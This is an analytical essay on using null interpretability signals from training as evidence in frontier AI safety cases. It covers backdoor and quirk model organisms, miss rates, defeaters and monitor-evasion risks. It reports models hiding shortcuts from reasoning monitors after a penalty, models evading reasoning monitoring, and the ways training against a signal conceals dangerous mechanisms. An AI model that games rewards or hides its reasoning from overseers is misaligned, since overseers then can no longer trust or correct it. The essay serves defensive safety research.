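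Szablewski and colleagues provide the best evidence for taking this seriously. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity.

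With the oracle's help, the blinded investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from another quirky model's outputs, and 10.8% for models that had learned it during a realistic version of their original preference training. If false alarms are rare, one failure to find the quirk would lower a 10% prior probability that it is present to about 6.1% at the first detection rate, 8.5% at the second and 9.0% at the third. A team that tested only planted quirks that are easier to find would overestimate the evidential value of its null results.

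Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted quirks may be easy to find partly because the fine-tuning data are stylistically unnatural. They expect quirks that form earlier in training to be harder to find. But they did not test any developmental signals, and mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect planted backdoors to differ from natural deception. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) points out that an attacker can choose a backdoor's trigger at random, whereas a naturally deceptive model's behaviour has to arise from its architecture and training data. A defence that relies on the trigger being random might therefore fail against natural deception. But the difference can also help the defender, because a developer has access to the whole training process, including the data, and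 that may be enough to find the trigger even if the model's internals obscure it.

One reply to the objection is to build better test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that many published test models had lost general abilities during fine-tuning. They recommend checking for this and then averaging the planted model's weights with the original's, which keeps some of the planted behaviour while undoing part of the damage. A team could also use averaging to weaken a planted mechanism until the method no longer detects it. However, an averaged model has no training history of its own, so it can't be used to test a signal measured across checkpoints.

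Unnatural planted mechanisms aren't always easier to detect. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Using artificial mechanisms can therefore bias the measured miss rate upward or downward, so a team can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

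It is safer to use many training recipes, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and report the miss rate for each. If the rates vary widely and nobody knows which recipe best resembles the natural case, the highest rate is the most cautious choice.

Emergent misalignment partly avoids the objection, because researchers don't directly teach the broader harmful behaviour. The trait-space monitor's 1.8% miss rate therefore applies to a mechanism that is closer to natural than a backdoor with a chosen trigger. The mechanism is still only partly natural, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on data selected for being harmful.

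## How a null signal can enter a safety case

Even with a carefully measured miss rate, a company deciding whether to release a model needs an explanation of how the null result bears on the model's safety and what else the decision depends on. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation put this explanation in a safety case, and AI developers have begun to borrow the practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context.

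### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

A safety case starts from a claim about outcomes. In one of Buhl and colleagues' examples, the claim is that an AI system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as test results, can support each directly. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including the system version, who may use it and for how long. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

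*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups arguments by the reason they give for safety. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A null signal would mostly support an argument for trustworthiness, because it concerns what formed inside the model. Clymer and colleagues think evidence from a model's internals could be strong in principle but is hard to use at present, partly because the tools for examining them may not have enough resolution to rule out dangerous reasoning everywhere in the model.

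A defeater is a reason to doubt some step of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Suppose a team claims that no backdoor formed because its signal stayed flat. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a phrase that makes the model misbehave. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a fault in the measurement code. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the signal, even if it was flat, gives little support to the claim, perhaps because the method can't detect backdoors. Most objections to null signals are undercutting.

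Barrett and colleagues also describe a step called substitution, which replaces a claim about something measured with a claim about something useful. In the backdoor example, the team replaces "the signal did not move" with "no backdoor formed". A side-claim must justify the replacement, and here it would consist of the first four premises of the argument from null signals. If the team leaves out the side-claim, reviewers may check the measurement thoroughly but never examine these premises, which are the weakest part of the argument.

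### Evidence from training or evidence at release?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the AI literature treats a system as safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. They contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the safety case. They want evidence from a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Without it, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already believed.

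A null developmental signal is a failure to find a problem, though researchers look for the problem earlier, during training. The signal would fit better in a safety case based on how the model was developed if the team had decided before training what it would do if the signal moved, and could point to decisions it had made differently because of the signal.

### What existing proposals ask for

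Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) contains the most detailed proposal for using a model's internals. ASL-4 is a capability level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model can cause a catastrophe. All the evidence in the sketches is hypothetical, and the post says that none of them fully succeeds.

In the interpretability sketch, a developer breaks the model's internal activity into features and identifies those linked to deception or harmful plans. The developer then monitors these features while people use the model. If the features stay inactive, that is a kind of null result, although it concerns the finished model rather than its training.

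The sketch includes tests of whether this null is informative. The developer first tries the method on three models deliberately trained to misbehave, without using any information about how they were trained. The features of concern have to activate every time these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off also has to prevent the harmful behaviour, as evidence that they help to cause it. A red team that knows the method but not the specific features then tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection.

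These requirements would be a good starting point for developmental signals, but three test models are too few to establish a low miss rate. A method that detects all three could still miss up to 63% of similar models, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also points out that repeated rounds against a red team could tune the method to the kinds of models the red team knows how to build.

The sketch also addresses features that the method never learned. The developer estimates how many training examples it takes to create a backdoor and how many the method needs to learn a feature, then analyses enough of the training data for the method to see that many. Suppose a backdoor takes 250 documents, roughly the number in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, and the method needs 100 examples. The developer would have to analyse at least 40% of the training data to expect to include 100 of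 the 250 documents, and more to be confident of including them. Anthropic acknowledges that the numbers might be impractical.

A different sketch is closer to a developmental argument. Anthropic considers it hard to show in general that a model isn't malign, but thinks it may be possible to rule out specific ways it could become malign. For example, post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, might amplify a malign persona the model had already learned. To rule this out, the developer would study the effects of each stage of post-training.

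In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes making safety claims machine-readable. Each claim is a record with six fields: property, description, metric, value, evidence and context. Software checks these records and blocks a release that breaks the developer's safety policy. Zhao mentions the absence of deceptive circuits as a property a record could express, but doesn't work out how to measure it. The worked examples cover properties such as resistance to manipulated images and the accuracy of a chatbot's documents.

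One of Zhao's examples uses a developmental signal. After training, a program checks whether the loss on held-out data stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the data. If it did, the program records that training converged, and claims about the model's performance count only after it does so. This is a sensible way to catch a broken training run, but it would be poor at detecting dangerous mechanisms, since a network can change a great deal while its loss is flat.

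The format also makes it easy to record more certainty than the evidence supports. A record with the value "true" for "no deceptive circuits" would leave out the miss rate. Zhao deals with a similar problem in another example. A dataset either contains private information or doesn't, but a model trained on it may have memorised some of that information to an unknown degree. After training, the yes-or-no record therefore becomes a score between 0 and 1, based on attempts to extract the information. A record of a null signal should likewise include the measured error rates and their uncertainty.

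### What published safety documents rely on

Google DeepMind's public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. The company argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert, and that the model lacks at least one.

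*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers. They praised the case's clear structure but found its main claim much broader than apparently intended. The claim doesn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" includes the tools and software around it. The case applies to internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also wanted the case to state and justify how long it would remain valid, because developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack. A claim based on a null signal could easily have the same faults, especially if it is only that "no dangerous mechanism formed".

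In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety and security report on that model, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did. He also highlights that it can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. According to TNW (2026), around forty researchers asked developers in July 2025 to publish results on how well they can monitor such reasoning, along with their methods and limitations, in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

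These examples are too few to establish whether any developer relies on developmental signals, but they suggest how a developer could report them. The 2025 request would work equally well for a null signal, and would give readers the information about methods and limitations they need to judge how much weight to give it.

### Four possible roles

The most ambitious use of a null signal is as the only support for the claim that no dangerous mechanism formed. The argument then works only if all five of its premises are true. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. To raise that to 95%, each premise would need about a 99% chance. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, where seven components each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. A model can be safe even if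 the argument for its safety fails, so the probability that it is safe may be higher than 59%.

Such figures are rough. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence numerically and one had a positive view. But the likelihood ratio leads to a similar conclusion. To lower the probability of a dangerous mechanism from 10% to 0.1%, a null needs a ratio of about 0.009, so the blind share could be no more than about 0.9%. Nobody has evidence for a limit near that low for dangerous mechanisms in general, so present methods can't fill this role.

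A null signal could support a bounded claim about one tested class of mechanism. This requires a precise definition of the class, planted examples from across it, and a measured miss rate. Trait-space monitoring of emergent misalignment comes closest to meeting these requirements, as long as the model and the fine-tuning method resemble the tested ones. The LLC and susceptibilities don't meet them yet because they have no published miss rates.

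A more modest role is to corroborate behavioural tests and inspection of the final model. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a new piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a claim, C, that already has the support of earlier evidence, E₁:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose that a model that has passed its behavioural tests has a 95% probability of being free of dangerous mechanisms, and that a harmless model gives a null 80% of the time. If the method misses 10% of the dangerous mechanisms that survived the tests, a null raises that probability to about 99.3%. If it misses 60% of them, a null raises it only to about 96.2%.

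When a null signal is used to corroborate behavioural tests, the relevant miss rate is the signal's miss rate on mechanisms those tests have already missed. These may be unusually hard to detect by any method. A team that wants to use a null this way should therefore plant mechanisms that pass its behavioural tests and count how many the signal misses. The evidence so far justifies giving null developmental signals only a little weight as corroboration.

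The least demanding use of a developmental signal is to trigger closer inspection. If the signal changes, researchers examine that part of training more carefully. If it doesn't, they still run all their usual tests, so the null isn't used as evidence in the safety case. The signal only needs to take little enough time and compute to run, and raise few enough false alarms that people keep investigating when it changes. The team should also decide in advance who will investigate an alarm and what would justify stopping the training.

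Present methods can already point researchers to changes worth investigating in small models. For example, the local learning coefficient (LLC) led Hoogland and colleagues to discover that their regression network had become worse at handling unusually large inputs. A signal with a high miss rate can still be useful for this purpose, provided that nobody cuts back on other tests when it detects nothing.

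### A bounded claim in full

An invented example shows how much a team would have to specify. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for 2,000 steps and measures the per-token susceptibilities of its attention heads. Its claim might read:

"Fine-tuning run F did not create a mechanism that makes the model write insecure code when a particular phrase appears. The evidence lowers the odds of such a mechanism by a factor of at least 15."

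The second sentence is there because Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can often defend a weaker, probabilistic claim with more confidence than an absolute one. The safety case would also include these details:

| Part of the claim | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Mechanism class | A phrase of one to five tokens that raises the rate of insecure code by at least 20 percentage points |
| Minimum frequency | The phrase occurs at least once per 1,000 tokens of the fine-tuning data |
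| Data measured | 200,000 tokens, drawn at random from the fine-tuning data |
| Components | All attention heads, but no feed-forward blocks |
| Checkpoints | One every 100 steps, or 21 including the starting point |
| Detection rule | A numerical limit on how far any group of tokens may move, fixed before the run |
| Miss rate | 0 of 59 planted mechanisms missed, for an upper limit of 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 3 alarms in 30 harmless runs, for an upper limit of 24% |
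| Scope | The exact weights at step 2,000; any further training ends the claim |

The two upper limits give a likelihood ratio of at most 0.05/0.76, or about 0.065, hence the factor of 15. Both limits hold with at least 90% confidence. A reader who gave this type of mechanism a 2% chance before the run would lower it to about 0.13%. If the same reader gave dangerous mechanisms of all kinds a 10% chance, that figure would fall only to about 8.3%.

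The argument depends on four smaller claims. The first is that the method would probably have detected the mechanism, which the planted examples support. The second is that the signal stayed within its limit during run F, which the measurement log supports. The third is that run F resembles the test runs closely enough for their error rates to apply. The fourth is that the released weights are the ones the team measured, which a digital fingerprint of the file can confirm.

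Supporting the claim would cost roughly $9.5 million, plus the cost of the training itself. The planted runs, the harmless runs and run F make 90 runs, each with 21 checkpoints, so the team would need 1,890 measurements, at the price of about $5,000 each that Baker and colleagues reported for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The team could reduce the cost by measuring fewer checkpoints or components, but it would have to do the same in the test runs and accept the resulting miss rate.

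### Doubts about the claim

The team should list every serious doubt it knows of, including those it can't resolve:

| Defeater | Type | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds a phrase that triggers insecure code | Rebutting | Withdraw the claim and find out why the signal missed it | None found |
| The measurement code was faulty | Undermining | Run the same code on a planted model just before and after run F | Answered |
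| The sample contained too few examples of the phrase | Undercutting | At the minimum frequency, expect about 200 examples | Answered |
| The mechanism formed too slowly to stand out | Undercutting | Include slow-forming plants and compare the first checkpoint with the last | Answered |
| The mechanism lies in the feed-forward blocks | Undercutting | Plant some mechanisms by training only those blocks and report their miss rate separately | Partly answered |
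| Real mechanisms are harder to detect than planted ones | Undercutting | Use several training recipes and report the worst miss rate | Open |
| The team trained against the signal or left out earlier runs | Undercutting | Publish a list of all runs and of every use of the signal | Depends on honest records |

A mechanism that depends on a rarer phrase would still be dangerous, but it wouldn't defeat this claim because it falls outside the claim's scope. The minimum frequency of once per 1,000 tokens is far higher than an attacker would need, judging by the experiments on poisoned pre-training data. The rest of the safety case would have to deal with rarer phrases by other means, such as filtering the training data.

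The safety case itself needs to address the open doubt about planted mechanisms listed in the table. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) discuss simplifications that are strictly false but may be "true enough" for a particular decision, and want a safety case to identify them and justify relying on them. Treating planted mechanisms as stand-ins for real ones is such a simplification. It may be true enough for deciding which checkpoints to inspect, but not for deciding to skip a behavioural test. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to state what they don't understand and whether it matters. That statement would be a good place to list any unexplained changes in the signal.

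### When training keeps the signal quiet

A null signal is much weaker evidence if the team has trained the model to produce it. Training that penalises a signal rewards any change that reduces it. The dangerous mechanism might not form, or it might form in a way that doesn't trigger the signal. Both produce a null, and a miss rate measured before that training doesn't account for the added pressure to escape detection.

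Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs would produce a dangerous mechanism. A detection method with a 5% miss rate and a 20% false-alarm rate gives a null result in 5 of those 100 runs and in 720 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 0.7% of the runs with null results are dangerous. The team then adds a training penalty on the signal. The mechanism no longer forms in 60 of the 100 runs, but it forms undetected in 30 of the other 40. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, 768 of the 960 harmless runs also give null results. The penalty has cut the number of dangerous runs from 100 to 40, but about 3.8% of the runs with null results are now dangerous, over five times the earlier share.

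Something similar has happened with another signal, a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

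If a monitor caught every shortcut the model discussed and no others, its miss rate would have risen by the same amount. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model took a shortcut on some task, and the monitor never raised false alarms. A null result would have lowered that chance to about 1.2% before the penalty, but only to about 3.9% after it. Someone who looked only at the discussed shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

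The damage probably depends on what the training rewards. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that support it or are unrelated to it. In one task, a model had to track coin flips, and a length penalty made it use abbreviations that researchers could no longer interpret with confidence. A penalty on a developmental signal might do similar harm if the model needs the mechanism behind the signal to earn its reward. This is an extrapolation, since written reasoning is part of the model's output and a susceptibility is a measurement of its weights.

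Anthropic's interpretability sketch rules out this problem with a commitment never to use the monitored features in training. According to the commentary on the sketch, this could be a significant drawback if such training turned out to be useful, and a weaker commitment might be enough. For developmental signals, a ban on explicit penalties wouldn't be sufficient, because a team that keeps adjusting its data or learning rate until an alarm disappears is also training against the signal, only more slowly. *Patterning* demonstrated that changes to the training data can alter susceptibilities.

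Discarded runs matter even if nobody changes the settings. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a training recipe always produces a dangerous mechanism, and that otherwise it never does. With the same error rates as before, a single null lowers the probability to 0.7%. If the team gets two alarms, restarting after each, and then a null, the probability is about 14%, higher than at the start. After four alarms and a null, it is about 78%. A safety case that mentioned only the last run would be badly misleading, so the team has to report every run of the recipe.

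An alarm should still lead to changes, but after fixing the problem, the team needs new evidence that the fix removed the mechanism behind the problem and not just the alarm. It could measure the miss rate again under the new procedure, or use a separate signal that had no influence on the fix.

### Whether to admit such evidence now

The main reason to use null signals now is to build practice. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers start writing safety cases before the methods are mature, and keep records of possible evidence throughout development. Such records are especially important for developmental signals, because developers can't later measure a checkpoint they didn't save. Regular use would also show how often harmless runs raise alarms and which changes remain unexplained. Researchers need this information to interpret future nulls, and they won't get it if developers wait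 until the method is ready.

The argument against including a null signal in a safety case is that weak evidence can make people too confident. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. They add that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Clymer and colleagues cite the related concern that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers fail to notice the omissions. A null signal could make this worse, because a flat curve with a technical name looks impressive and a busy executive may not ask what the measurement could have missed.

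As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, since the UK Ministry of Defence and others have considered risk cases and rejected them. But someone outside the company should at least try to build a model that contains the mechanism and still gives a null result, because one success would reveal more about the method than many ordinary null results.

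The two positions are compatible if developers separate recording a null from relying on it. A developer can publish its null signals now, with the methods and the list of runs, while assigning a likelihood ratio of 1 to any null without a measured miss rate. Reviewers can check this by removing the null from the safety case and asking whether the developer would still release the model. If it wouldn't, the developer is relying on the null and needs to measure the method's miss rate.
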